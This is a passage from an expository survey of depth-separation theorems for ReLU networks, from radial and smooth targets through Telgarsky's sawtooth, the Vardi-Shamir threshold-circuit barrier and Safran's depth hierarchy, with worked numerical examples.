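on the unit ball, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 in every dimension. But at $d = 100$ its values never exceed $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so a network that always outputs zero is off by less than a millionth. The lower bound concerns networks that come within about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ of $f$ everywhere.

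When $\kappa$ grows with $d$, a width bound that is exponential in $d$ may reflect dependence on $\kappa$ instead. For example, if $\kappa = d^{5/2}$, then $e^{cd} = e^{c\kappa^{2/5}}$. Safran and colleagues therefore asked whether small depth-3 networks can approximate some target that small depth-2 networks cannot, with the Lipschitz constant, the accuracy and the radius of the domain all independent of $d$.

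### Balls, ellipsoids and cones

Removing the oscillation from the target does not by itself give a separation for smooth targets at constant accuracy. The ball indicator of Safran and Shamir changes value only once along each ray from the origin. The lower bound extends to the indicator of every ellipsoid $\|Ax + b\| \le r$ with $A$ invertible, because an invertible change of variables turns the ellipsoid into a ball and the first layer can absorb that change. These functions are natural targets, since a network needs something like them to decide whether two points are close. But the lower bound rules out only squared errors below order $1/d^4$, and an indicator jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

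Safran and Shamir also studied the continuous function $\max\{0, \|x\|_1 - 1\}$, where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A depth-3 ReLU network of width $2d$ computes it exactly. A depth-2 ReLU network bends only along hyperplanes, one per neuron, while this function bends along a surface with $2^d$ flat faces. A single hyperplane runs close to only a small part of that surface. For a distribution in a shell of thickness $\tau$ around the surface, Safran and Shamir proved that a depth-2 network needs width at least of order $\min\{1/\tau, e^{cd}\}$, up to logarithms, to get the squared error below order $\tau^2$. This bound is polynomial in $1/\tau$ until $\tau$ is exponentially small in $d$. They conjectured that depth-2 networks need much more width than the bound shows.

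The tamest radial example is the cone $f(x) = \max\{0, 1 - \|x\|\}$, which has height 1 at the origin, falls with slope 1 and then stays at zero. Two cones make a ball with a sloping edge. The combination

$$\Big(\frac{r}{s} + 1\Big)\, f\Big(\frac{x}{r+s}\Big) - \frac{r}{s}\, f\Big(\frac{x}{r}\Big)$$

equals 1 up to distance $r$ and then falls linearly to 0 at distance $r + s$. If small depth-2 networks could approximate the cone very closely under every distribution, a pair of them would approximate a ball indicator, which contradicts the earlier theorem.

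This step multiplies any error in the approximation of the cone by the factor $r/s$. The edge must be thin enough to approximate a jump, which requires $s$ of order $d^{-7/2}$ when $r$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so the factor is of order $d^4$. The ball indicator is hard to approximate to a root-mean-square error of order $d^{-2}$, so this step shows the cone to be hard only at an error of order $d^{-6}$, which is $10^{-12}$ at $d = 100$.

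This does settle one thing. No width that is polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ is enough to approximate every 1-Lipschitz radial function to within $\epsilon$, since putting $\epsilon = d^{-6}$ into such a formula would give a polynomial-width network for the cone. (The hard distribution here is a rescaled copy of Eldan and Shamir's, with its heavy tail. The sine above gives the same conclusion on the unit ball, for weights up to about $2^d/d^3$.)

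### Radial functions at fixed accuracy

For radial targets the answer to the 2019 question is no. Safran and colleagues proved that for every 1-Lipschitz radial function on the unit ball, a depth-2 network of width

$$\exp\big(O(\epsilon^{-9}\log(d/\epsilon))\big)$$

comes within $\epsilon$ of it at every point. For fixed $\epsilon$ this is a power of $d$. The activation function can be any that satisfies Eldan and Shamir's approximation condition. The result runs against the picture of ridges and ripples, in which a sum of ridge functions seems bound to fail on anything round, and the proof shows how it succeeds.

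1. **Random directions.** Average the exponential neuron $e^{\langle w, x\rangle}$ over all unit vectors $w$. The average depends only on $z = \|x\|$, and it is
$$F_d(z) = 1 + \frac{z^2}{2d} + \frac{z^4}{8d(d+2)} + \cdots$$
An average of $36/\epsilon^2$ such neurons, with suitable directions, is within $\epsilon$ of $F_d(\|x\|)$ on the whole unit ball. The number of neurons doesn't depend on $d$.

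2. **Ordinary activations.** A few neurons with the activation actually in use can imitate each exponential, which brings the width to order $\epsilon^{-3}$.

3. **Single powers.** For a small number $\eta$, combine $F_d(\eta z), F_d(\eta^2 z), \dots, F_d(\eta^k z)$ with coefficients that cancel every power of $z$ below $z^{2k}$. The powers above $z^{2k}$ carry extra factors of $\eta$ and are negligible. The coefficients are huge, though. Even for $\|x\|^2$ the multiplier is $2d/\eta^2$. The network therefore has to reproduce $F_d$ far more accurately than the final answer requires, and the width for $\|x\|^{2k}$ comes to $\exp(O(k^2\log(d/\epsilon)))$.

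4. **Polynomials.** An even polynomial of degree $n = 2\lceil 32\epsilon^{-3}\rceil$ comes within $\epsilon/2$ of any 1-Lipschitz function of $\|x\|$ on $[0,1]$, with coefficients up to $2^n$. Adding up networks for its separate powers multiplies the exponent by another factor of $n$, and $n^3$ is of order $\epsilon^{-9}$.

Suppose the hidden constant were 1 and $d = 100$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the exponent $\epsilon^{-9}$ is 512, and the width would be $(2d)^{512}$, or about $10^{1178}$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the exponent is a billion, and the width would be a number with about 2.3 billion digits. The actual constant makes the width even larger, because the exponent $n^3$ in the proof is about $1.3 \times 10^8$ in the first case and $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ in the second.

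The same paper also proves a bound of $\exp(O(d\log(1/\epsilon)))$, which is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ for fixed $d$. The proof blurs the target slightly so that its high frequencies decay, then applies a Barron-style result. With the constants again set to 1, this bound is $10^{100}$ at $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound that is polynomial in $d$ is smaller only above about 11 billion dimensions.

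A bound polynomial in $d$ answers the theoretical question but doesn't show whether networks of realistic size are enough. The functions may still be easy to approximate, since a general proof can use far more neurons than necessary. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, no neurons are needed, because a 1-Lipschitz radial function varies by at most 1 over the unit ball, so the constant halfway between its largest and smallest values is within 0.5 of it everywhere.

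The cone at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is a fairer test, and one can do it by hand. Some combination of 1, $\|x\|^2$ and $\|x\|^4$ is within 0.068 of the cone on the whole unit ball. The fourth power looks like the difficult part, but it is a sum of $d^2$ ridge functions:

$$\|x\|^4 = \frac16\sum_{i<j}\big[(x_i+x_j)^4 + (x_i-x_j)^4\big] - \frac{d-4}{3}\sum_i x_i^4.$$

At $d = 100$ there are 10,000 directions. About 280 ReLU neurons for each pair direction and 400 for each coordinate keep the total error below 0.1, so fewer than three million neurons are enough.

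The number of directions rises steeply at higher accuracy. Accuracy 0.01 takes a polynomial of degree 28 in $\|x\|$, and writing $\|x\|^{28}$ exactly as a sum of powers $\langle w, x\rangle^{28}$ requires at least $\binom{113}{14}$ directions at $d = 100$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$. A cleverer network might avoid polynomials, but the theorems describe the same pattern, in which the exponent of $d$ grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

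### Any smooth target, under the uniform distribution

The 2019 result leaves open whether a non-radial target could be hard. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, proved that none is when the inputs are uniform on a cube. For every target on $[-1,1]^d$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, some depth-2 ReLU network reaches root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ with a width that is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $L/\epsilon$. The first-layer weights can even be drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't depend on the target, with only the output weights adjusted to fit it.

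The proof is easiest to follow for a periodic target. Write it as a sum of waves $\sqrt2\sin(\pi\langle K, x\rangle)$ and $\sqrt2\cos(\pi\langle K, x\rangle)$, where the frequency vectors $K$ have integer entries. If $\alpha_K$ is the coefficient of the wave with frequency $K$, then the mean square of the target's gradient is $\pi^2\sum_K \alpha_K^2\|K\|^2$. The Lipschitz condition keeps this below $L^2$. Hence the waves with $\|K\| > k$ have a combined mean square of at most

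$$\frac{L^2}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

in any dimension, and the network can ignore them once $k$ is of order $L/\epsilon$.

Each remaining wave is a ridge function, which ReLU neurons can approximate, so only the number of waves matters. An integer vector of length at most $k$ has at most $k^2$ nonzero entries, so for fixed $k$ there are at most on the order of $d^{k^2}$ such vectors. Reflection makes a non-periodic target periodic but doubles the period.

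The polynomial is again enormous. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $d = 100$, the proof uses $k = 4$, which gives about $10^{23}$ waves, and the width bound involves the square of that number. The same inequality also limits how hard a target can be under the uniform distribution. Every nonzero $K$ has length at least 1, so a periodic target with Lipschitz constant 1 has a standard deviation of at most $1/\pi$. Without periodicity the limit is $2/\pi$, about 0.64. In 100 dimensions, a non-periodic target with Lipschitz constant 1 may differ by 20 between opposite corners of the cube, but a constant approximates it with root-mean-square error at most 0.64, because hardly any inputs lie near the corners.

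Hsu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, but only for networks with random first-layer weights. One of their hard functions is a multiple of $\sin(\pi(x_1 + \dots + x_\ell))$. This is a single ridge function, so a depth-2 network whose first-layer weights can be chosen freely needs only neurons with weight vectors along that one direction.

Together with the 2019 theorem, this implies that a smooth target that separates the depths at constant accuracy can't be radial on a ball of constant radius, and its input distribution must be far from uniform.

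### A smooth target that needs depth

In 2024 Safran and colleagues, this time with Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant, found such a target. They took it from circuit complexity. The inner product mod 2 of two strings of $d$ bits is

$$\mathrm{IP}(x, y) = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots + x_dy_d \mod 2,$$

which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. For 1101 and 1011 there are two such positions, so the value is 0. This is the relative of parity that depth-2 threshold circuits with bounded weights cannot compute without exponential width, as András Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993.

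The first problem is to make the function smooth. The $2^{2d}$ pairs of strings are the corners of a cube in $2d$ dimensions. Shrinking this cube to fit inside the unit ball puts neighbouring corners a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ apart. The function's value can flip between neighbours, so its Lipschitz constant grows like $\sqrt d$.

The remedy is to give each pair of strings its own tag, a point in a ball of radius 0.8 in $2d$ dimensions. This ball contains $2^{2d}$ points at least 0.4 apart, enough for every pair. If we add points until no more fit, the balls of radius 0.4 around them must cover the large ball, whose volume is $2^{2d}$ times that of each small one. The full input has $4d$ numbers, half for the tag and half for the shrunken bits, and the distribution is uniform on small cubes of side $1/(12\sqrt d)$, one per pair of strings. The tags keep any two cubes at least 0.28 apart,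 whatever the bits. The target is 0 or 1 on each cube, so its Lipschitz constant is at most about 3.6 in every dimension.

In high dimension, the unit ball contains exponentially many points that are at least a constant distance apart, and a function whose Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the dimension can take unrelated values at all of them. A radial function can't do this, because its value depends only on the distance from the origin.

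A depth-3 network of width $2d$ matches the target exactly on every cube. For each position, two ReLU neurons in the first hidden layer compute whether both bits are 1, and their combined output is constant within each small cube. The second hidden layer takes the number of positions where both bits are 1 and computes a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

### From most inputs to all inputs

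The lower bound covers depth-2 networks whose average error is small, while the 1993 theorem covers only circuits that are right on every pair of strings. Much of the proof connects these two cases.

Suppose a narrow depth-2 network has squared error at most $\tfrac1{400}$ on the target. Averaging over positions within the cubes gives a network that does nearly as well on their corners. Since the proof assigns tags to strings at random, a network of moderate size can't extract useful information about the answer from the tags. This leaves a network that computes IP on random strings with squared error at most $\tfrac1{398}$. Rounding gives a wrong answer only where the error is at least $\tfrac12$, so the rounded output is right on about 99% of the pairs, but the bound doesn't restrict which pairs are wrong.

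The next step makes three changes to turn a particular pair, which may be a bad one, into a random-looking pair with the same answer.

- **Masking.** Draw random strings $x'$ and $y'$. Modulo 2,
$$\mathrm{IP}(x,y) = \mathrm{IP}(x+x',\,y+y') + \mathrm{IP}(x',y') + \mathrm{IP}(x+x',\,y') + \mathrm{IP}(x',\,y+y').$$
Joining the four pairs on the right end to end gives one pair of strings of length $4d$, with the same inner product as $x$ and $y$.
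- **Padding.** Each of the four blocks is uniformly random by itself, but together they still carry traces of $x$ and $y$. If both are all zeros, for example, the four blocks are identical. Appending many random bits dilutes the traces, and the answer survives as long as the padding contains an even number of positions where both strings have a 1.
- **Shuffling.** A random permutation of the positions leaves the inner product alone and hides where each bit came from.

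The resulting strings are not exactly uniform, and most of the technical work is showing that the difference raises the network's average error by at most a constant. Repeating the procedure polynomially many times and averaging the answers then gives a value on the correct side of $\tfrac12$ for any given pair, with overwhelming probability. The failure probability is so small that some set of random choices works for all $2^{2d}$ pairs.

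A depth-2 network can do all of this. Adding a fixed bit modulo 2 either leaves $x_i$ unchanged or replaces it with $1 - x_i$, so the weights and biases can absorb this step, along with the padding and the shuffling. The output layer takes the average. Replacing the neurons with staircase functions and thresholding the output turns the network into a depth-2 threshold circuit that is correct on every pair. By the 1993 theorem, that circuit must be exponentially wide, so the original network must be too.

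### How much the 2024 theorem excludes

The theorem doesn't rule out a narrow network with exponentially large weights, because the 1993 theorem also assumes bounded weights. Removing that assumption by this route would require solving the open problem of depth-2 threshold circuits with arbitrary weights.

The accuracy of 0.05 is a root-mean-square error, or a squared error of $\tfrac1{400}$. The theorem as stated therefore allows a small shallow network to have up to 99% less squared error than the constant function $\tfrac12$. Safran and colleagues add that their technique can raise the $\tfrac1{400}$ to anything below $\tfrac1{16}$, which would limit the reduction to about three-quarters.

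With 100 inputs ($d = 25$), the distribution's roughly $10^{15}$ cubes together occupy about $10^{-123}$ of the unit ball's volume. This extreme concentration is why the theorem doesn't contradict the one for uniform inputs on the cube. The paper describes the target as non-oscillatory, and it doesn't oscillate along rays from the origin, but its values on different cubes are close to random coin flips.

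For comparison, the paper lists the accuracy at which each earlier lower bound applies when the target has a constant Lipschitz constant and most of the inputs lie in the unit ball.

| Result | Inputs | Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | radial, heavy tail | radial, oscillating | $d^{-5}$ |
| Daniely | pair of spheres | reducible to radial, oscillating | $d^{-3}$ |
| Safran and colleagues (2019) | radial, heavy tail | cone | $d^{-7}$ |
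| Venturi and colleagues | independent coordinates, heavy tail | oscillating | $d^{-5}$ |
| Safran and colleagues (2024) | small cubes in the unit ball | inner product mod 2 | constant |

The exponents are rough and don't all use the same convention. Eldan and Shamir's $d^{-5}$ is a squared error, as in the calculation above. Daniely's published sine would give a squared error of $d^{-6}$. The $d^{-3}$ comes from a slower sine, with frequency of order $d^{3/2}$, which still has about $d$ half-waves where the inner product of two random points usually lies, enough for an exponential bound. For the cone, the 2019 theorem as stated needs a root-mean-square error of order $d^{-6}$, or $d^{-12}$ when squared. Under any convention, every accuracy except the last shrinks as $d$ grows.

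In the 2026 results, as in the older ones, $rL$ grows with the dimension $d$. The Gaussian target of Bortolotto and colleagues has slope up to about $8\pi d$ at a typical distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, so $rL$ is about 25,000 at $d = 100$ and the squared accuracy again scales like $d^{-3}$. In Safran's hierarchy, whose inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, $rL$ is $2^{\Theta(d^3)}$.

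## Networks with more than three layers

The separations so far compare depth 3 with depth 2 and need high-dimensional inputs. A different argument works for much deeper networks with only one input. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) bases it on a function that folds an interval in half. A network that repeats the fold doubles the number of bends in its output with every layer.

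### The sawtooth

The tent function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU neurons compute it there:

$$f(x) = 2\sigma(x) - 4\sigma(x - \tfrac12).$$

As $x$ moves from 0 to 1, $f(x)$ covers $[0,1]$ once forwards and once backwards. For any function $g$, the graph of $g(f(x))$ is therefore the graph of $g$ squeezed to half its width, followed by its mirror image. Let $f^k$ be the tent function composed with itself $k$ times. Its graph consists of $2^k$ straight pieces that alternately rise and fall between 0 and 1, with slopes $2^k$ and $-2^k$. A network of depth $k+1$ with two neurons in each hidden layer computes $f^k$ on $[0,1]$. Since all its layers are the same, a recurrent network that applies one small block $k$ times also computes $f^k$.

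Adding neurons to a layer creates bends much more slowly. The sum of two piecewise linear functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces has at most $p+q$ pieces, while their composition can have as many as $pq$. Take a ReLU network with one input and $L$ hidden layers of width $m$. A neuron in the first layer has two pieces. A neuron in the second layer receives a sum of $m$ such functions, with at most $2m$ pieces, and applying the ReLU can double that number. Continuing in this way, the output of the network has at most

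$$(2m)^L$$

pieces. The width is in the base and the number of layers is in the exponent.

A function with too few pieces cannot follow the sawtooth. Telgarsky tests it at the $2^k$ points $0, 2^{-k}, 2\cdot 2^{-k}, \dots$, where $f^k$ alternates between 0 and 1, and asks only that the network be on the correct side of $\tfrac12$. A function with $t$ pieces crosses the level $\tfrac12$ at most $2t-1$ times, so it divides the line into at most $2t$ intervals and gives one answer on each. Intervals that contain one or two test points account for at most $4t$ points. All the others lie in intervals with three or more points, where the correct answers alternate, so the network gets at least a third of them wrong. Its error rate is therefore at least $(2^k - 4t)/(3\cdot 2^k)$. With $t = (2m)^L$, an error rate below $\tfrac16$ requires

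$$m > 2^{(k-3)/L - 1}.$$

For $k = 20$, the sawtooth has 1,048,576 pieces, and 20 hidden layers with 40 neurons in total compute it exactly. A shallower network can do several folds per layer. One layer of $2^j$ neurons computes $f^j$, so $L$ layers of width $2^{20/L}$ are enough when $L$ divides 20.

| Hidden layers | Width needed for an error rate below 1/6 | Width that is enough for the exact function |
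|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 65,537 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | at least 182 | 1,024 |
| 4 | at least 10 | 32 |
| 5 | at least 6 | 16 |
| 10 | at least 2 | 4 |
| 20 | at least 1 | 2 |

The sawtooth needs a far smaller network with twenty hidden layers than with one, but the second layer accounts for most of the reduction. If $L+1$ hidden layers of width $w$ compute the sawtooth in this way, then $L$ hidden layers of width $w^{(L+1)/L}$ can too. For a fixed number of layers, one extra layer therefore saves only a polynomial factor. The saving is exponential only if the depth of the deeper network grows with $k$.

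*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) measures error as the average absolute difference over the cube $[0,1]^d$. For every $k$, some ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ neurons computes a function that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons can approximate with an average error below $\tfrac1{64}$. At $k = 20$, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 neurons, and the shallow networks have at most 20 layers and about a million neurons. For $k$ up to 12, the deep network has more neurons than the shallow ones.

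The exponent in $k^3$ is 3 because the theorem also covers networks with threshold, maximum and piecewise polynomial units, and the degrees of polynomials multiply from layer to layer. For ReLU networks alone, $k$ layers with $2^k$ neurons make at most about $2^{k^2}$ pieces, so a sawtooth with order $k^2$ folds is enough. Zhao gives a simpler version of this kind, in which the average error is at least $\tfrac1{32}$.

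The target's slope grows exponentially with $k$. At $k = 20$, two inputs about a millionth apart can have outputs 0 and 1. Rescaling can reduce the slope only by making the input range huge or the output tiny. Telgarsky pointed out that the benefit of depth here can disappear in a statistical analysis based on Lipschitz constants.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this objection precise by measuring the size of a network with a norm that includes the rescaling in each layer. By that measure the sawtooth gains little or nothing from depth. The tent function, which folds at $\tfrac12$, shows why. If the peak of one tent is lower than $\tfrac12$, the next tent receives inputs only on its rising side, so it adds no bends and only shrinks the function further. Each fold needs a layer that stretches its input by a factor of two, and $k$ such layers stretch it by $2^k$.

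The sawtooth is also useful for computing some tame functions. On $[0,1]$,

$$x^2 = x - \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{f^j(x)}{4^j}.$$

Dmitry Yarotsky and others used sums of this kind to approximate smooth functions. Stopping after 10 terms approximates $x^2$ with an error of at most $4^{-11}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. This takes 10 hidden layers with three neurons each, two for the next fold and one to carry the running total. Each further hidden layer divides the error by four. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 724 neurons for the same accuracy as the 10-layer network, because a piecewise linear function that close to $x^2$ must have that many bends. Depth therefore reduces the number of neurons even for a function with slope at most 2, but the reduction depends on the accuracy required, and the efficient network again becomes deeper as that accuracy increases.

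### Why fixed depths stayed open

Neither method gives an exponential gap between depth 3 and depth 4, or between any two fixed depths of 3 or more. The tube argument applies only if every neuron is a ridge function, and a neuron in a second hidden layer isn't one. Counting pieces gives only polynomial gaps between fixed depths.

In 2020 Vardi and Shamir linked the lack of progress to an old open problem about threshold circuits. They proved that, for reasonably well-behaved targets and inputs, a separation between depth 4 and any larger fixed depth would settle that problem. Here a separation means that networks of polynomial width can approximate the target to every inverse-polynomial accuracy at the larger depth but not at depth 4.

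The proof starts from their simulation of large weights, in which a network of depth $3k+3$ with polynomially bounded weights replaces one of depth $k$ with weights of any size. It has four steps:

1. An extra layer clips the network's output to the range $[-B, B]$ of the target, which can only reduce the error. $B$ is polynomial in $d$.
2. The new network rounds every input coordinate to a grid of polynomial fineness. Rounding could be disastrous, because large weights can make the original network extremely steep. But along any one coordinate the network has only polynomially many linear pieces, by Telgarsky's count, and its output stays between $-B$ and $B$. A piece with slope $\gamma$ is therefore at most $2B/\gamma$ long. All the steep pieces together are so short that a random input rarely lands near one.
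3. On the grid, the network has to give nearly correct outputs for finitely many inputs. Vardi and Shamir express this as a system of linear inequalities for the weights and show that it has a solution in which every weight has only polynomially many binary digits.
4. The inputs and weights are now strings of bits. A threshold circuit with small weights can carry out all the additions, multiplications and ReLUs on these strings.

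The finished network has one layer that turns the input into bits, then a threshold circuit of depth $3k+1$, and then an output layer that turns the bits back into a number.

The simulation puts two conditions on the input distribution. Step 2 needs a distribution that isn't too concentrated in any one coordinate, since otherwise many inputs could fall on the steep pieces. The conversion to bits needs almost-bounded support, meaning that nearly all inputs lie in a box of polynomial size. For these inputs, each coordinate takes only polynomially many values after rounding, so a layer of polynomial width can compute its binary digits. Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a ball satisfy both conditions.

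Now suppose that some target separates depth $k \ge 4$ from a larger fixed depth $k'$. The simulation of the depth-$k'$ network contains a threshold circuit of depth $3k'+1$. If a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth $k-2$ computed the same function, it could replace this circuit. The resulting network would have one layer for the bits, $k-2$ layers for the new circuit and one output layer. It would then approximate the target at depth $k$, which contradicts the separation. Therefore no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth $k-2$ computes this function, which is a new theorem about circuits.

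| Depth of the shallower ReLU network | What a separation from a larger fixed depth would prove about threshold circuits |
|---|---|
| 3 | nothing that anyone has derived |
| 4 | some function is hard at depth 2, even with arbitrary weights |
| 5 | some function is hard at depth 3 |
| 6 or more | some function is hard at depth 4 or more |

Circuit theorists have tried for decades to prove the statements in the last three rows, and a separate obstacle applies to the final row. In 1997 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied what they called natural proofs. Such a proof uses a property that many functions have, that an efficient algorithm can check from a function's table of values, and that no function with small circuits has. Most proofs of circuit lower bounds have this form.

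Cryptography relies on pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Small threshold circuits of depth 4 compute candidates for such functions. The algorithm in a natural proof would distinguish these candidates from random functions, because it checks for a property that a random function often has and a function with small circuits never has. So if the candidates are secure, no natural proof can show that a function is hard for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more.

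Vardi and Shamir also showed that radial functions, the usual targets, cannot separate depth 3 from any larger fixed depth when the input distribution is also radial. If a network of fixed depth and polynomial width approximates such a target, then so does a depth-3 network of polynomial width. The deep network must approximate the target well along at least one ray from the origin, where its output depends only on the distance. A depth-3 network can apply this function of the distance in every direction, using Eldan and Shamir's construction. Eldan and Shamir's shell function therefore cannot separate depth 3 from depth 4.

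A target that depends on only one coordinate is even less useful for separating fixed depths. If a polynomial-size network of fixed depth approximates it, fixing the other coordinates at suitable values leaves a network of one variable with polynomially many pieces. A single hidden layer can reproduce that network with about one neuron per piece, so depth 2 is enough. The same holds for sums of one-coordinate functions when the coordinates are independent. Telgarsky's sawtooth is a one-coordinate target that no fixed depth computes efficiently, so it doesn't separate one fixed depth from another. Separating depth 3 from depth 4 would need a new kind of target.

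### Safran's hierarchy

Safran found one in August 2026. Here $k$ is a depth. For every $k \ge 2$ and every dimension $d \ge 2$, the theorem provides a target with values in $[0,1]$ and Lipschitz constant 1, together with an input distribution, such that

1. a ReLU network of depth $k+1$ and width at most $Cd^4$ computes the target exactly, where $C$ is a fixed constant;
2. every ReLU network of depth $k$ and width at most
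$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)},$$
with weights of any size, has squared error at least $\tfrac1{24}$.

The width of the efficient network does not depend on $k$, and the lower bound on the shallower network's width depends on it only slightly. For $d = 100$, even a network of depth 100 needs more than $6 \times 10^{25}$ neurons in some layer to approximate a target that a network of depth 101 computes with polynomial width.

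**Copies of a hard function.** The construction starts with a tent in the first coordinate, $h_0(x) = \max\{0, 1 - |x_1|\}$, with inputs uniform on the cube $(-1,1)^d$. A network of depth 1 has no hidden layer, so it computes a linear function plus a constant. Its best approximation to $h_0$ is the constant $\tfrac12$, with mean squared error $\int_0^1(\tfrac12 - t)^2\,dt = \tfrac1{12}$.

Next, Safran places a tiny cube of side $2r$ at each of the $2^d$ corners of a larger cube and puts a shrunken copy of $h_0$ in each. One hidden layer can create all these copies. Let $\tau$ be a function that rounds each coordinate to $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate. For an input in one of the tiny cubes, $\tau(x)$ is the corner, so

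$$S(x) = \frac{x - \tau(x)}{r}$$

is the position within the tiny cube, magnified to full size. Then $h_0(S(x))$ contains a copy of $h_0$ at every corner. Telgarsky's fold makes two copies of a function, and this layer makes $2^d$ of them with only $4d$ neurons, because it folds all the coordinates at once.

Repeating the step $k-1$ times makes copies of copies. Each input can then be described by a list of $k-1$ corners, each on a much finer scale than the one before, followed by a position $u$ in the smallest cube. The target depends only on $u$, and each copying layer removes one corner from the list and magnifies the rest. The $k-1$ copying layers and the hidden layer for the tent give $k$ hidden layers, or depth $k+1$.

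**Moving the corners.** Without a further change, this target is easy for a shallow network to handle, because two neurons can bend inside every copy. The hyperplane $x_1 = \tfrac12$ passes through half of the tiny cubes, and $x_1 = -\tfrac12$ passes through the other half. Safran prevents this by shifting each corner slightly, so that no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of the tiny cubes. No arrangement can lower this bound, since a hyperplane can always pass through $d$ chosen points.

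The copying layer has to undo these shifts, so a polynomial number of neurons must be able to compute them. Safran draws order $d^3$ random subsets of the coordinates and uses the parity of the number of negative coordinates in each. Each parity is a ridge function that $2d$ ReLU neurons compute, so the layer needs order $d^4$ neurons. A fixed matrix with tiny entries turns the parities into a shift in $d$ dimensions.

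The matrix must keep every set of $d+1$ shifted corners off a common hyperplane, and there are up to about $2^{d^2}$ such sets. Doing this for all of them at once requires entries with order $d^2$ binary digits. The gap around a hyperplane depends on determinants of $d$ rows of such numbers, which can be as small as $2^{-Cd^3}$ for another constant $C$. The tiny cubes must fit into this gap, so $r$ is also exponentially small in $d^3$.

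Consider a network of depth $k$ and width $w$ used to approximate the target. Each neuron in its first hidden layer switches on at one hyperplane, which meets at most $d$ of the $2^d$ outermost cubes. At least $2^d - wd$ of these cubes therefore meet none of the hyperplanes. In each such cube, the first layer is linear and can be merged into the second, so the network has only depth $k-1$ there. The target within that cube is an exact copy of the target for depth $k-1$.

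The same reasoning applies to the copy, one level down, and each level costs at most a factor of $1 - wd/2^d$. After $k-1$ levels no hidden layer is left, and the remaining linear function has squared error at least $\tfrac1{12}$. Altogether, the network's squared error is at least

$$\frac1{12}\Big(1 - \frac{wd}{2^d}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

At the permitted width, $wd/2^d$ is at most $1/(2(k-1))$, so the factor in brackets, raised to the power $k-1$, is at least $\tfrac12$. This gives the bound $\tfrac1{24}$. The proof only counts hyperplanes, so the result does not depend on the size of the weights.

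For $d = 100$ and $k = 3$, the theorem covers depth-3 networks of width up to

$$\frac{2^{100}}{400} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{27}.$$

The bound is stronger well below that width. A depth-3 network with a trillion neurons in each hidden layer has squared error within two parts in $10^{16}$ of $\tfrac1{12}$, so it does practically no better than the constant $\tfrac12$. With the constants in the proof, the depth-4 network has about 1.1 billion neurons in each of its two copying layers, plus three for the tent. With the same constants, the largest width that the theorem rules out at depth 3 exceeds the width of the depth-4 network from $d = 31$ on.

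**How the theorem avoids the barrier.** Shrinking a function's domain by a factor $r$ makes the function $1/r$ times steeper. To keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, Safran stretches the inputs instead, which moves all of them to distances between $2^{c(k-1)d^3}$ and $2^{C(k-1)d^3}$ from the origin. For large $d$, a box of polynomial size contains no inputs, so the distribution does not have almost-bounded support and Vardi and Shamir's reduction doesn't apply.

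The reduction fails when it converts the input to bits. The last binary digit of an $n$-digit number is a sawtooth function of that number with order $2^n$ pieces, and a network of fixed depth and polynomial width cannot produce that many when $n$ is of order $d^3$. Scaling the inputs back into a cube of side 2 does not help either, because it bounds the support but concentrates the distribution on exponentially small cubes, which violates the other condition.

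This theorem covers ReLU networks of every depth, but its inputs have no counterpart in practice, because each coordinate needs order $d^3$ binary digits before the target can be evaluated. Safran regards lowering the radius to a polynomial as the main open problem. When the shallower network has depth 4 or more, that would require either a breakthrough on threshold circuits or a failure of one of the other conditions. Separating depth 4 from depth 3 is not known to have such a consequence, so it is the natural place to start.

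### Exact computation

One way to remove the exponential scale is to require exact computation, meaning that the shallow network must equal the target at every point of a region. No input distribution or error tolerance is involved. The functions that ReLU networks can compute are the continuous piecewise linear ones, so the targets are of this kind.

If a network must equal a function exactly, depth matters even in two dimensions. A depth-2 ReLU network on the plane bends only along whole lines, and its change of slope across each line is the same everywhere on that line. The function $\max\{0, x, y\}$ bends along three rays that meet at the origin, so no depth-2 network of any width equals it, even on a small neighbourhood of the origin. Depth-2 networks can still approximate it arbitrarily well on any bounded region.

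Safran uses such corners to separate depth 4 from depth 3. The basic function is the pyramid $\max\{0, 1 - \|x\|_1\}$, where $\|x\|_1$ is again the sum of absolute values. There are $2^{d-1}$ points whose last coordinate is 0 and whose other coordinates are all $\pm 1/(d-1)$. Near each of them, the function restricted to a suitable plane is $\max\{0, \min\{x,y\}\}$. Two extra neurons turn this into $\max\{0,x,y\}$, so no depth-2 network can match the pyramid around any of these points.

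Suppose that a depth-3 network computes the function exactly. If none of its first-layer hyperplanes passed through one of the points, the first layer would be linear nearby and the network would have depth 2 there, which is impossible. So every point lies on some hyperplane. As in the hierarchy theorem, Safran shifts the points so that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. The first layer then needs at least

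$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{d}$$

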